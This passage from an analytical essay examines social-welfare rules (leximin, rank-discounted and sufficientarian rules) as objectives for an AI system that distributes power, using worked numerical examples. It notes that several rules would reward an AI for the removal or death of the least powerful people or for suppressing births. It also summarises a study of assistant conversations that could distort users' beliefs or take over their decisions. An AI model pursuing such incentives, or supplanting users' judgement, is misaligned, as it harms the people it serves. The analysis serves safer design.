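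*Leximin population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1996) contains the best-known extension of leximin. To compare populations of different sizes, its critical-level leximin adds imaginary people at the critical level c to the smaller population until the sizes match, then applies leximin. With c = 1, adding someone with 3 bits to (2, 2, 6) is an improvement, because (2, 2, 3, 6) is better than (1, 2, 2, 6). Removing someone with 2 bits is a loss, because (1, 2, 6) is worse than (2, 2, 6). The rule's axioms include Hammond equity and independence of the utilities of the dead, which prevents the wellbeing of people who have already died from affecting later choices.

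Under this rule, adding one person just above the critical level can outweigh large losses of power for everyone else. Four people with 1.01 bits each rank above three people with 10 bits each, because the shorter list becomes (1, 10, 10, 10). In a priority-weighted sum, it would take a great many people just above the critical level to outweigh a few very powerful ones. The system would also still gain from the removal of anyone below 1 bit. Setting c = 0 ends that incentive, but the system would then reduce everyone to 0.01 bits to add one more person with 0.01 bits.

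*Escaping the Repugnant Conclusion* (Asheim and Zuber, 2012) defines critical-level leximin differently. It compares the shorter list with the same number of lowest entries from the longer one, and uses the critical level only if all of these match. Adding a fourth person with 3 bits to (2, 2, 6) then makes the outcome worse, because the three lowest levels become (2, 2, 3). The addition could be an improvement only if the newcomer had at least 6 bits, as much as the most powerful person already there. This version leads to the reversed repugnant conclusion, as Bossert's maximin does.

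Asheim and Zuber's own proposal is a rank-discounted rule, which lies between this leximin and a priority-weighted sum:

W = Σ βʳ (u(x₍ᵣ₎) − u(c))

Here x₍ᵣ₎ is the level of the rth-lowest person, u is an increasing function, and β lies between 0 and 1. The rule approaches their version of leximin as β approaches 0, and the weights become equal as β approaches 1.

With β = ½, u(x) = x and c = 1, the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and their sum never exceeds 1. A population whose members have 1.01 bits each therefore can't score more than 0.01, however large it is, which blocks the repugnant conclusion. The rule also blocks the reversed one, because two people with 9 bits each score 6 while one person with 10 scores 4.5. Asheim and Zuber proved that rules of this general form avoid all three conclusions exactly when they give some weight to people other than the worst-off and the weights have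 a finite total.

Even so, the rule would be a dangerous reward for an AI system. The list (2, 2, 6) scores 1.375. Removing one of the people with 2 bits raises the score to 1.75, because the person with 6 bits moves up a rank and their weight doubles. Adding someone with 3 bits lowers the score to 1.31, although 3 is well above the critical level. A newcomer needs 3.5 bits to leave the score unchanged, or 3.75 if the population also includes a stranger in another town with 4 bits. The rule violates separability, as Asheim and Zuber acknowledge, so a system that served one town would need information about power elsewhere.

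Zuber's population-adjusted maximin multiplies the lowest level by a factor that grows with the population. Suppose the factor is 1 for one person, 1.5 for two, 1.75 for three and 1.875 for four, and never reaches 2. Three people with 2, 2 and 6 bits of power then score 3.5. If one of the people with 2 bits dies, the score falls to 3, but if both die, it rises to 6. The rule also requires a scale with a meaningful zero and meaningful ratios, so it can give different results depending on whether power is measured in bits or in numbers of goals.

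The rules compare as follows, with c = 1 wherever they use a fixed critical level:

| Rule | Power at which a fourth person joining (2, 2, 6) is neutral | One person with 2 bits leaves | Unwelcome conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P at ξ = 1 | Infinite | Better | Very sadistic, reversed repugnant |
| P with a critical level | 1 bit | Worse | Very sadistic, repugnant just above c |
| Maximin | Any level from 2 bits up | No change | Reversed repugnant |
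| Critical-level leximin (Blackorby and colleagues) | 1 bit | Worse | Repugnant just above c |
| Critical-level leximin (Asheim and Zuber) | None (worse below 6 bits, better from 6 up) | Better | Reversed repugnant |
| Rank-discounted, β = ½ | 3.5 bits | Better | None of the three |
| Population-adjusted maximin | 1.87 bits | Worse | None of the three |

Population-adjusted maximin does best in this table, but it still counts the birth of a baby with 0.1 bits of power as a serious loss unless the designer measures power over a lifetime.

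### Can a designer take population out of the score?

To avoid rewarding killing, the comparison has to include everyone who is alive when the system decides, with 0 bits for anyone who dies. Comparing only people who exist under every option would remove any gain from preventing births, but it would also leave out anyone who dies under one of the options. A killing that gave a survivor an extra tenth of a bit would then count as an improvement.

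Future children cause a different difficulty. Suppose three housing policies would lead to different births:

- Under X, Ana will have 3 bits and Ben 2.
- Under Y, Ben will have 3 bits and Cleo 2.
- Under Z, Cleo will have 3 bits and Ana 2.

If the system compares two policies at a time and counts only children who exist under both, Y beats X because Ben does better, Z beats Y because Cleo does better, and X beats Z because Ana does better. If it counts only children who exist under all three policies, it counts nobody, so the policies tie, even if Z leaves both its children with no power. Over several decades, most policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so few future people exist under every policy.

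A ban on influencing population size would be hard to obey. Clinics, rents and parental leave all affect how many people are born or survive, and a system barred from affecting survival could not practise medicine. Limits on the score can make the problem worse. Heitzig and Potham mention a population-wide baseline, one version of which allows an action only if the expected long-term score is at least as good as if today's P lasted forever. If the population grows from eight to ten billion and everyone keeps the same power, P falls by 0.32 bits, so the system would have to discourage births or give everyone more power.

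Dividing the sum inside P by the number of people removes this effect of size. The AI system still has an incentive to get rid of the least powerful people, because losing one of the people with 2 bits raises the adjusted score from 2.54 to 2.91.

Another approach accepts that some populations can't be ranked. *Quasi-orderings and population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1996) characterises rules that rank all populations of the same size but only some of different sizes. A designer could likewise treat an option as better only if it is better at every critical level in some range, such as 0 to 3 bits. The system would then not rank the birth of someone with 2 bits against no birth, and could leave the decision to the parents. But it would not rank that person's death against their survival either. Births and deaths need different treatment, because death takes something from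 a person who exists and preventing a birth does not.

The most promising repair removes the system's effect on births from its score. The designers supply a forecast of births, and the system evaluates every option as if exactly those births will happen. It is then rewarded for protecting the children's prospects but not for changing how many are born. Everyone on the list stays there until they would have turned 130, or some other age that nobody reaches, and counts as having 0 bits once they die. This works with leximin or P but not with maximin, because the dead would keep the minimum at 0. The repair also makes the system plan on a false assumption whenever its actions change the number of births, so it might build schools for children who are never born.

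The list has to be outside the system's control, or the system could still gain by leaving people off it. A civil register is an obvious source, but it often omits people without papers, who may be among the least powerful.

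## Would people give up or hide power to be helped first?

Even if an AI system can't change the list of people it serves, those people can change how they rank on it. Someone who wants more help might give up some of their power, for example by donating their savings. They might also avoid gaining power, perhaps by skipping a course that would have taught them a trade, or hide the power they have.

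### What each response gains or loses

Suppose an AI system serves n people, and person i has pᵢ bits of power without its help. The system has enough resources to add R bits in total. It can divide them as finely as it likes, and a given amount adds the same number of bits to anyone's power. If R is large enough to close every gap, maximin brings everyone to the same level:

L = (p₁ + … + pₙ + R)/n

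Now let one person change their power, or their apparent power, by one bit:

- **Destroying a bit.** The total falls by 1, so L falls by 1/n. The person who destroyed the bit loses 1/n, and so does everyone else. Destruction therefore doesn't pay by itself.
- **Building a bit.** L rises by 1/n. If the effort costs the builder as much as c bits are worth to them, building pays only if c is below 1/n. For the group as a whole, it is worthwhile whenever c is below 1.
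- **Concealing a bit.** The system sees a total that is 1 too low and brings everyone to an apparent level of L − 1/n. The concealer also has the hidden bit, so they end up with L + (n − 1)/n. They gain (n − 1)/n, and everyone else loses 1/n.

With 100 people, someone who destroys a bit loses 0.01 bits, while someone who conceals one gains 0.99. But if all 100 conceal a bit, the apparent level falls by 1, everyone ends up at L again, and any effort they made to hide it is wasted.

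If R is too small to reach everyone, the system helps only the people at the bottom, and n in these formulas becomes the number of people it helps. Suppose three people have 2, 2 and 6 bits, and R is 4. The system brings the first two to 4 bits and gives the third nothing. If the third person destroyed 4 bits to join the others at 2, all three would end up with 3.33. If the third person only pretended to have 2 bits, they would end up with 7.33 and the others with 3.33.

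Heitzig and Potham's softer rule creates the same incentives, since under these assumptions it also brings everyone level, whatever the value of ξ.

People can gain by giving up power when help comes in large pieces. Suppose Ana has 2.1 bits of power, Ben has 2, and the system can give only one of them a device that adds 3 bits. Maximin gives it to Ben, since (2.1, 5) has a higher minimum than (5.1, 2). If Ana first gives up 0.2 bits, the choice is between (4.9, 2) and (1.9, 5), so she gets the device and ends up with 4.9 bits instead of 2.1. Ben has the same reason to drop below her, and they could continue until one of them had nothing left to give up. Letting them use the device on alternate days would remove most of the incentive.

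### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan described a similar problem in his 1975 essay "The Samaritan's Dilemma". A helper decides whether to help, and a recipient decides whether to work more or less. Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, reproduces Buchanan's payoffs, where 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 their worst:

| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
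|---|---|---|
| Helper helps | Helper 4, recipient 3 | Helper 3, recipient 4 |
| Helper doesn't help | Helper 2, recipient 2 | Helper 1, recipient 1 |

The helper does better by helping, whatever the recipient does. The recipient knows this and works less, so the helper gets a payoff of 3 instead of 4. A believable threat to stop helping would make the recipient work more, but carrying it out would hurt the helper too.

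In *Altruism and Time Consistency*, Lindbeck and Weibull (1988) analyse how one party can free-ride on another's concern. One of their examples is a social bureau and its client. In *Efficiency-Enhancing Signalling in the Samaritan's Dilemma*, Lagerlöf (2002) traces the problem to the helper's inability to commit and compares its effect to a tax. If someone saves an extra dollar and the helper then gives them ten cents less, the saver faces an implicit tax of 10% on saving. In the model with n people, the implicit tax on building power is (n − 1)/n, or 99% if the system serves 100 people.

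Competition between recipients makes this worse, as Glazer and Kondo (2012) show in *Governmental Transfers and Altruistic Private Transfers*. In their model, a parent gives money to two adult children after seeing how much each has saved. The child who saves less gets more, partly at the other's expense, which leads to what Glazer and Kondo call a race to the bottom.

Suppose that the parent and both children have $30,000 each, the parent cares about each child's wellbeing as much as their own consumption, and the children value present and future spending equally. Glazer and Kondo's formulas imply that each child saves nothing and receives $10,000 from the parent, so each child spends $30,000 in the first period and $10,000 in the second. If the government instead taxes the parent $20,000 and pays each child $10,000 regardless of their savings, each child saves $10,000 and spends $20,000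 in both periods. The children are better off, and the parent has $10,000 left in either case.

### What a planner who expects these responses would do

A maximin system that accounted for how people would respond would not try to make everyone equal. Economists have studied the same choice in the theory of optimal taxation, which James Mirrlees developed in 1971. The tax authority observes people's incomes but not their abilities, and it knows that people will earn less if it taxes them more. In the Rawlsian version, the authority makes the worst-off as well off as possible.

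If the worst-off earn nothing and live on a grant funded by the tax, the authority should choose the rate that raises the most revenue. Suppose there is a single rate t and incomes are proportional to (1 − t)^e, where a higher e means that people respond more strongly. Revenue is then proportional to t(1 − t)^e, which is highest at

t = 1/(1 + e)

The best rate is 80% if e is 0.25 and 50% if e is 1. A rate of 100% raises nothing in either case.

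The same reasoning applies to power. Suppose a system serves 100 people and has no resources of its own, but can move power from one person to another. One person can't build any power. Each of the others can build b bits at a personal cost equivalent to b²/16 bits, so someone who keeps a share k of what they build will build 8k bits. If the system equalises completely, k is 1/100, so each of the 99 builds 0.08 bits and everyone ends up with about 0.08. If the system pools only half of what people build and divides it equally, each of the 99 builds about 4 bits. The person who can't build any then gets about 2 bits, 25 times as much as under complete equalisation, even though the others have about 4.

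Allowing inequality raises the lowest level, which is the reason Rawls gave for allowing it. But once the 99 have built their power, maximin favours pooling the rest, which would give everyone 4 bits. If people expect the system to do this, they won't build the power. The better plan therefore works only if the system can't abandon it later.

### Unused power and hidden power

Heitzig and Potham's measure scores people on what they could attain, rather than what they have attained. A surgeon who gives up work to surf may have a low income but can still attain many goals, so their score stays high. A system that used income instead would rank the surgeon among the least powerful and reward them for not working.

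The measure also counts some power that a person has yet to build. Suppose someone can attain 4 goals now and could attain 12 more after five years of training. With a discount of 10% a year and ζ = 2, they already have log₂ (4 + 12 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 3.0 bits. Someone with the same 4 goals and no chance of training has 2 bits, and someone who has finished the training has 4. A person who refuses to train therefore still scores higher than their present options alone would put them, which weakens the incentive to refuse.

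None of this prevents concealment, because the system has to estimate what people can do from what it observes. Someone who can attain any of 16 goals with certainty, one of which the world already meets, has 4 bits of power. If they deliberately make mistakes until the system estimates that they reach the other 15 only half the time, their measured power falls to log₂ (1 + 15 × 0.5²) ≈ 2.2 bits. Hiding savings or friends would have a similar effect. A related problem arises in computer networks when users split their traffic to gain a larger share, and designers of computing clusters look for strategy-proof rules, under which users never gain by misreporting their needs.

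People can sometimes be encouraged to save more when a helper can't observe their need directly. In Lagerlöf's model, a recipient who expects to be poor later has more reason to save, so saving is a sign of need, and recipients in greater need save more to show it. This works only if the helper treats saving as evidence of need. A system that looks only at present power would instead treat people who have built up more power as needing less help.

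Whether a system would predict that people will hide their power depends on its model of them. Heitzig and Potham assume that people adapt to what they have seen the robot do, but don't choose the best response to its policy, which they can't observe. This seems reasonable for a household robot whose owner learns its habits over time. A system with such a model could learn that people report less savings after it helps people who have little. But if a government announces that its AI system will help the least powerful first, people can hide their savings before the system has helped anyone. The assumption is weakest when the rule is public, and a rule for distributing power in a society probably should be public.

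### Do people already give up power to AI systems?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people hand over judgement to AI systems. It analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. AI models screened and classified the conversations without exposing them to human readers. In a validation test, more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

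Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over decisions that reflect their values. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for the other two was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, compared with less than 1% in software development. Some users asked Claude what to say to a partner, sent its wording and came back for the next message.

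Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of all conversations, users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some regretted messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

The study doesn't show strategic behaviour. Claude wasn't distributing help according to power, so users couldn't get help sooner by seeming helpless, and the transcripts don't show whether anyone would have tried. Sharma and colleagues also measured changes in people's beliefs, judgements and actions, not their capacities. Someone who lets Claude write a message may still be able to write one.

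The findings do suggest that people can give up judgement because it is convenient. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received positive ratings more often than average. A maximin system could reinforce this habit even if nobody tried to exploit the system. If it treated deference as a sign of low power, it would give deferential people more help, and they might then defer even more.

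### Which remedies would work?

A commitment to limit help gives people a reason to build power, but a maximin system would always break it, because refusing help would leave the worst-off person with less. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* finds that more altruistic helpers are less likely to hold firm. A ProMarket article on Buchanan's essay explains that he expected refusing help to be painful for the helper and looked to ethical rules and institutions for support. Designers would have to put the commitment outside the system's objective, for example in a law that fixes how much of people's gains the system may redistribute.

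Heitzig and Potham prove that their system would make binding commitments if it could, but only for the case of one perfectly rational person who is unsure what the system will do. In that case, the system commits to the policy it would have followed anyway, which helps the person plan. Preventing the Samaritan's dilemma is a different problem, because the system would have to commit to a policy that it would later abandon if it could.

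Audits deal with concealment directly. Suppose that hiding power gains a person g bits, the system catches them with probability q, and those it catches lose the gain and a further F bits. Hiding power then loses bits on average when q is greater than g/(g + F). If the system catches one person in ten, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain. A penalty that large could leave the person with the least power of all, and maximin would then count against imposing it. Audits of savings, skills and friendships would also be intrusive, and some people have good reasons to hide power, such as saving in secret to leave a violent partner.

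Help that complements effort avoids the need for threats. Sescon gives the example of a farming family that works four hours a day and doesn't have quite enough food. If a donor supplies more food than the family lacks, they may cut their work to two hours. If they have spare land and the donor instead provides a tractor and training, they may work eight hours. But a family with no spare land might rent out the tractor and work less. In data on Philippine households, Sescon found that gifts and remittances generally substituted for work, but complemented it among people who already worked long hours.

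Insurance can complement effort too. In a model by Neil Bruce and Michael Waldman, described on VoxEU, poor people don't invest in raising their income because they would pay for the investment and then lose their benefits. Coate (1995), in *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy*, shows that poor people may go without insurance if they expect charity to rescue them, and that giving them insurance rather than cash can avoid this. An AI system could likewise help people prepare for a loss of power instead of waiting to rescue them. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it might stop working at any step, which should discourage it from making people dependent on it. However, help that depends on effort does little for people who are unable to make an effort.

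The most reliable way to remove the incentives is to give support that doesn't depend on present power. The price is less priority for the worst-off. Suppose that three people have (1, 5, 5) bits and the system can add 9 in total:

| How the system divides its help | Share of a new bit that its builder keeps | Gain from hiding one bit | Lowest final level if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes every gap | 1/3 | 2/3 | 6.67 |
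| Closes half of every gap | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5.33 |
| Gives everyone the same | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Fixed support also has to replace flexible help, not just come before it. If the system gives each person 1 bit and then uses the other 6 bits to close the gaps, everyone still ends up with 6.67 bits and the incentives don't change. Glazer and Kondo found the same effect in families, where parents respond to a small government payment by cutting their own gifts by the same amount.

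A system can keep some priority for the worst-off by linking extra support to conditions that people can't easily fake and wouldn't bring on themselves. The paralysed resident from the earlier example could then receive more than others, and nobody else would have a reason to hide their power or stop building it.

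## Is enough power for everyone a better goal than the most for the least powerful?

Under maximin and leximin, the least powerful person has priority however well everyone is doing. If one person could attain any of a million goals (about 20 bits) and everyone else any of two million (about 21 bits), an AI system following either rule would still put the first person's next gain ahead of everyone else's. On the sufficiency view, or sufficientarianism, people have a special claim to help only while they have less than enough.

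The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated the view most famously in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), where he wrote that what matters morally is "not that everyone should have the same but that each should have enough". Suppose ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and only forty units exist. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. A system that applied maximin to units of medicine would choose the equal shares.

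Roger Crisp, in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), objected to giving priority among people who are all well off. He imagined a choice between giving fine wine to ten rich people and giving it to ten thousand even richer ones, and found it absurd to favour the ten just because they were slightly worse off. In his view, any non-trivial benefit to someone below a threshold comes before benefits to people above it. Benefits to people below the threshold matter more the worse off the recipient is, but among people above it, nobody has priority.

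### What would enough power be for?

A threshold in bits needs some connection to what people can do with their power. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that everyone should have the capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and to function as an equal citizen, including the ability to work, vote and appear in public without shame. Nussbaum's thresholds are similar. Her category "control over one's environment" includes effective participation in political choices, free speech and association, the right to hold property, and the right to seek work on equal terms with others.

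These standards differ from a sufficiency threshold in bits in two ways. Nussbaum sets a separate threshold for each capability, so more of one can't make up for too little of another. A person with 9 bits of consumer choice and no vote is below one of Nussbaum's thresholds, although their total looks ample. Anderson's standard is what someone needs to function as an equal, which rises when others become more powerful. If a few people command large AI workforces, a citizen who could once challenge a planning decision may no longer be able to, even if they can still attain all their private goals.

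Heitzig and Potham's appeal to minimal individual rights suggests a much lower threshold. They cite a 1996 article by the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura, part of a debate that Amartya Sen started in 1970. Sen proposed that each person should be decisive over at least one pair of options that differ only in a private matter. For example, if someone wants their own walls to be pink rather than white, society must not rank white higher.

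A guarantee of one bit of power differs from even the smallest right of this kind, because Sen's right covers a particular choice and the bit could come from any choice. A system could take away someone's choice of religion and still meet the guarantee by letting them choose their curtains. To protect rights, a designer has to name the choices that matter and set a threshold for each.

### Three rules for a threshold

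Even with a single threshold θ, "enough for everyone" does not determine what to do when some people will fall short whatever happens. Three rules give different answers:

- **Headcount.** Minimise the number of people with xᵢ < θ.
- **Total shortfall.** Minimise Σ max(0, θ − xᵢ), the number of bits it would take to bring everyone up to θ.
- **Shortfall first.** Minimise the total shortfall, and break ties by choosing the highest sum x₁ + … + xₙ.

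Suppose θ is 3 bits, a sure choice among eight goals. Three people now have (1, 2.8, 6), and an AI system has four policies open to it:

| Policy | Levels of power | People below 3 bits | Total shortfall | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (0, 3, 6) | 1 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| F | (2, 2.8, 6) | 2 | 1.2 | 10.8 | 2 |
| G | (2, 2.8, 9) | 2 | 1.2 | 13.8 | 2 |
| H | (2.1, 2.2, 6) | 2 | 1.7 | 10.3 | 2.1 |

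The headcount rule picks E, taking the first person's only bit to raise the second person by a fifth of a bit, because only the second can cross the line. Total shortfall ties F with G. The shortfall-first rule picks G, since the third person gains 3 extra bits without anyone else losing power. Maximin picks H because the first person has a tenth of a bit more than in G, although the second has 0.6 bits less.

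The headcount rule suits Frankfurt's medicine example, but it rarely suits power. In the example, someone with four units of the medicine dies just like someone with none, so only the number who reach five matters. By contrast, a person with 2 bits of power can do a good deal more than a person with none, even if 3 bits would be enough. One practical advantage of the rule is that the system only has to know who is below the threshold, not by how much. *Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, 2023) gives three different sets of axioms that lead to the headcount rule.

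Minimising total shortfall also has a flaw, because it gives the worst-off no priority over others below the line. It is the same as maximising the sum of everyone's power, with each person's power capped at θ. Suppose θ is 3 bits, one person has 1 bit and eleven have 2.5 each. Taking away the first person's only bit and giving each of the others a tenth of a bit lowers the total shortfall from 7.5 bits to 7.4.

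The economists Walter Bossert, Susumu Cato and Kohei Kamaga have studied a family of rules that can avoid this. Kamaga, Cato and Bossert (2021), in *Critical-level Sufficientarianism*, measure people's gains and losses from the threshold on a transformed scale. In the notation used here, a rule of this kind first compares

Σ (g(xᵢ) − g(θ)), over everyone below θ

and, if that is equal, compares the same sum over everyone above θ. The function g is increasing, and if it flattens out as power rises, a bit counts for more the less a person has. With g(x) = −2⁻ˣ, the first person's loss in the last example counts as 0.5 and the eleven gains together as only 0.13, so the rule rejects the change.

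The family takes its name from the critical level, the level at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) later generalised the family by letting the critical level differ from the threshold. It showed that the critical level can't be below the threshold, given strong Pareto and priority for people below the threshold.

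A rule that treats the people below the threshold as a population in their own right can violate strong Pareto. Suppose the threshold is 3 bits and the critical level is 1. Adding someone with 2 bits to that population is then an improvement, so having one such person below the threshold is better than having nobody there. The rule therefore ranks a world whose only inhabitant has 2 bits above one where the same person has 9, although strong Pareto requires the opposite ranking.

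This result brings back the problem with births and deaths for an AI system. If the critical level is at least 3 bits, the system's score improves whenever someone with 2 bits drops off the list, so the designer still needs a fixed list that includes the dead.

Thresholds are also incompatible with Heitzig and Potham's delay invariance axiom. Compare (4, 4) with (3.5, 9). Nobody is below 3 bits in either list, so the shortfall-first rule chooses the second for its higher sum. If everyone then has to wait longer for every goal and loses one bit, the lists become (3, 3) and (2.5, 8), and the rule chooses the first. This reversal seems right if people lose something important below 3 bits, but it is hard to defend if the designers picked 3 arbitrarily.

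### A floor under an AI system's other aims

A threshold can also limit a system whose main job is something else. An assistant might do as much as possible for its user, subject to

Iₕ ≥ θ for every person h whom its actions affect.

Such an assistant doesn't have to promote everybody's power. It only has to leave other people enough.

Suppose that an assistant can produce these results, in bits:

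| Action | User | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Full help | 9 | 0 |
| Careful help | 6 | 2 |
| Shared help | 5 | 2.5 |
| Nothing | 4 | 2 |

With no constraint, the assistant gives full help and leaves the bystander powerless. The user-only assistants in Yang and colleagues' grids often did the same to a lesser degree. With a power floor of 1 bit, the assistant gives careful help. Maximin would choose shared help, which leaves the user with 1 bit less than careful help does.

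A floor of 1 bit also protects a person's last choice better than a high inequality aversion does. Heitzig and Potham's objective needs ξ = 33 to protect that choice in a world of eight billion people, and it then protects a powerful person's ninth bit just as strongly. A floor protects the first bit in a population of any size, and the designer can choose a moderate ξ for power above the floor.

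#### Why a limit on the total is not enough

The constraint that Heitzig and Potham mention, which keeps the population's long-term score from falling, may do nothing for an individual. Suppose 100 people have 5 bits each, and look at a single moment with ξ = 1. The sum inside P is 100 × 2⁻⁵ = 3.125. If one person falls to 0 bits and the other 99 rise to 5.55, the sum becomes

1 + 99 × 2^(−5.55) ≈ 3.11

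A lower sum means a higher P, so the constraint allows the system to take away everything one person has if each of the others gains about half a bit.

A high ξ changes this, because the lowest level can never be below P/ξ. If P stays at its starting value or above, nobody's power can fall below

5 − (log₂ 100)/ξ

This guarantee is negative at ξ = 1, and so useless, but it is about 4.3 bits at ξ = 10. For eight billion people with 5 bits each, the guarantee at ξ = 10 is only 1.7 bits. Uncertainty weakens it further if the constraint applies to the expected value of the sum, because a one-in-a-thousand outcome can then leave someone another log₂(1000)/ξ bits lower, or about 1 bit at ξ = 10. A constraint on the total therefore protects individuals only as a side effect of strong inequality aversion, and it protects them less as the population grows.

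#### When no action meets the floor

A floor for each person has a different weakness, which is that the system may be unable to meet it. Raise the floor in the assistant's example to 3 bits, and every action breaks the constraint, including doing nothing. The designer has to decide in advance what happens then:

- **Drop the constraint.** The assistant goes back to full help and leaves the bystander with 0 bits. A program that handles an impossible constraint by ignoring it would do this just when the bystander is most vulnerable.
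- **Do nothing.** The bystander keeps 2 bits, but careful help would leave them just as well off and give the user two more.
- **Minimise the total shortfall.** The assistant chooses shared help. This turns the constraint back into an objective, and the designer has to pick one of the three rules after all.
- **Lower the floor to what inaction would leave.** Each person must end up with at least θ or the level they would have if the assistant did nothing, whichever is lower. The bystander's floor becomes 2 bits, and the assistant gives careful help.

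The last version always leaves a permissible action if the system can choose to do nothing. Unlike a baseline for everyone's gains and losses, it doesn't protect power that people should not have. For example, Ana could lose 3 of her 12 bits when the system frees Ben from her control, because she would still be far above the floor.

But this version never requires the assistant to help anyone. The assistant may leave a person with 0 bits if they would have had 0 bits without it. This version also fails when several systems cause the same harm. If two assistants each push a box into the same doorway, neither makes the bystander worse off than if it had done nothing, because the other box would still block the way. For a private assistant, a duty not to push people below the floor is probably enough, but a system that runs a city's services should also aim to reduce shortfalls.

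### Casal's objections

Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) is the most influential criticism of the sufficiency view. As *Why not More Equality?* explains, she separates a positive thesis, that it matters that people live above a certain threshold, from a negative thesis, that certain further distributive requirements are irrelevant. According to Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), she concludes that sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but can't replace them.

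Her objection to the negative thesis concerns people above the threshold. Nielsen (2017) describes it as the worry that inequality between the super-rich and people who barely have enough would not be a concern of justice. Shortfall first has this problem. With θ at 3 bits, it ranks (3, 3.1, 20) above (8, 9, 9), because nobody in either list is below the threshold and the first list's total is 0.1 bits higher. In the first list, the third person can attain about a million goals, while the other two can attain eight or nine.

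One reply, from Liam Shields, is that reaching the threshold changes our reasons to benefit people but doesn't necessarily remove them. *Why not More Equality?* calls his position agnosticism, rather than indifference, about inequality above the threshold. A designer can follow Shields by applying a priority-weighted sum, such as Heitzig and Potham's, above the threshold. That sum would prefer (8, 9, 9). Another reply, from *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, is that sufficientarians should also accept limitarianism, the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount. An upper limit makes more sense for power than for most goods, since people with enormous power can use it to control others. Anderson's standard has a similar effect, because its threshold rises with other people's power, which keeps them from getting too far ahead.

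Casal's other objection is that any threshold looks arbitrary. If it is set at 3 bits, a person with 2.99 bits has an absolute claim and a person with 3 bits has none. A low threshold leaves out people who still have little, and a high one makes almost everyone a priority. If shortfalls are measured in plain bits, the shortfall-first rule also reduces to maximising the ordinary sum when everyone is above the threshold. The same happens when everyone is below it, because minimising the total shortfall then maximises the sum.

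Crisp tentatively suggested that eighty years of high-quality life would be enough for anyone, a far higher standard than escaping poverty. Anderson and Nussbaum offer a better threshold, based on abilities such as voting, leaving an employer or refusing a marriage, because gaining these makes a real difference to a person's situation. Their threshold is still vague, but so is the line between childhood and adulthood, and countries still set a voting age.

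How much a vague threshold matters also depends on the rule. In the example with policies E to H, the headcount rule picks E alone only if the threshold is above 2.8 bits and no higher than 3. The total shortfall rule ranks G first, alone or tied with F, at every threshold above 2.3 bits, so a designer who uses it doesn't need to decide between 2.5 bits and 5.

Sudden jumps are harder to defend. Cato calls absolute priority for people below the threshold "the very heart of sufficientarianism", and this priority violates continuity when the rule compares shortfalls first. The rule ranks (2.9, 9), (2.99, 9), (2.999, 9) and so on below (3, 3), but it ranks their limit, (3, 9), above (3, 3). In *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, Cato and Chung connect continuity with Aristotle's principle that we should treat like cases alike.

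Absolute priority also brings back part of the problem with maximin. The city's engineering programme would raise the paralysed resident from 1 bit to 1.007, but it fails the shortfall test if it leaves a million others with 1.58 bits. A programme that left them with exactly 3 bits would pass, even though each of them would drop from 512 goals to eight.

The remedy is to make the priority large but finite, by maximising

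Σ xᵢ − λ Σ max(0, θ − xᵢ)

Each bit below the threshold then counts 1 + λ times as much as a bit above it. At λ = 100, the resident's gain of 0.007 bits counts for about 0.7 and the million people's loss counts for 6 million, so the system rejects the programme. The rule satisfies continuity, and an error in someone's estimated power near the threshold has only a small effect. However, enough gains above the threshold can outweigh a shortfall below it, which a strict sufficientarian would not accept. Combining a low floor that the system may not breach with a softer priority up to a higher threshold would keep an absolute guarantee at the lowest levels of power, where it matters most.

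### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls and Harsanyi each predicted what people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer put groups of students in roughly that position. *Choosing Justice* (1992) reports 98 experiments at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

In the basic design, five students first learned about four principles for distributing income:

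- the highest possible income for the worst-off (maximin)
- the highest average income
- the highest average income with a guaranteed floor
- the highest average income with a cap on the gap between top and bottom

The students practised by choosing a principle and then drawing an income class at random, with real payments scaled down from yearly incomes. The group then discussed the principles, usually for about 25 minutes, and tried to agree unanimously on one by secret ballot. The group's choice determined the range of payments, and each student received one of them at random. If the group failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

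Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78% chose the highest average with a floor. Ten chose the highest average without one, a few chose a limit on the gap, and only one chose maximin. All 76 groups that had to agree unanimously and could talk for as long as they liked reached agreement. The seven groups that failed to agree were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly called the vote after five minutes.

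Many students explained that they didn't want anyone to starve but wanted to keep a reason to work. The floor's popularity doesn't seem to depend on a shared background. Polish and North American students differed in their values, aspirations and attitudes to risk, yet under the same conditions 9 of 12 Polish groups and all 14 North American groups chose a floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also varied the stakes, framed some payments as losses, and removed every mention of justice from one set of experiments.

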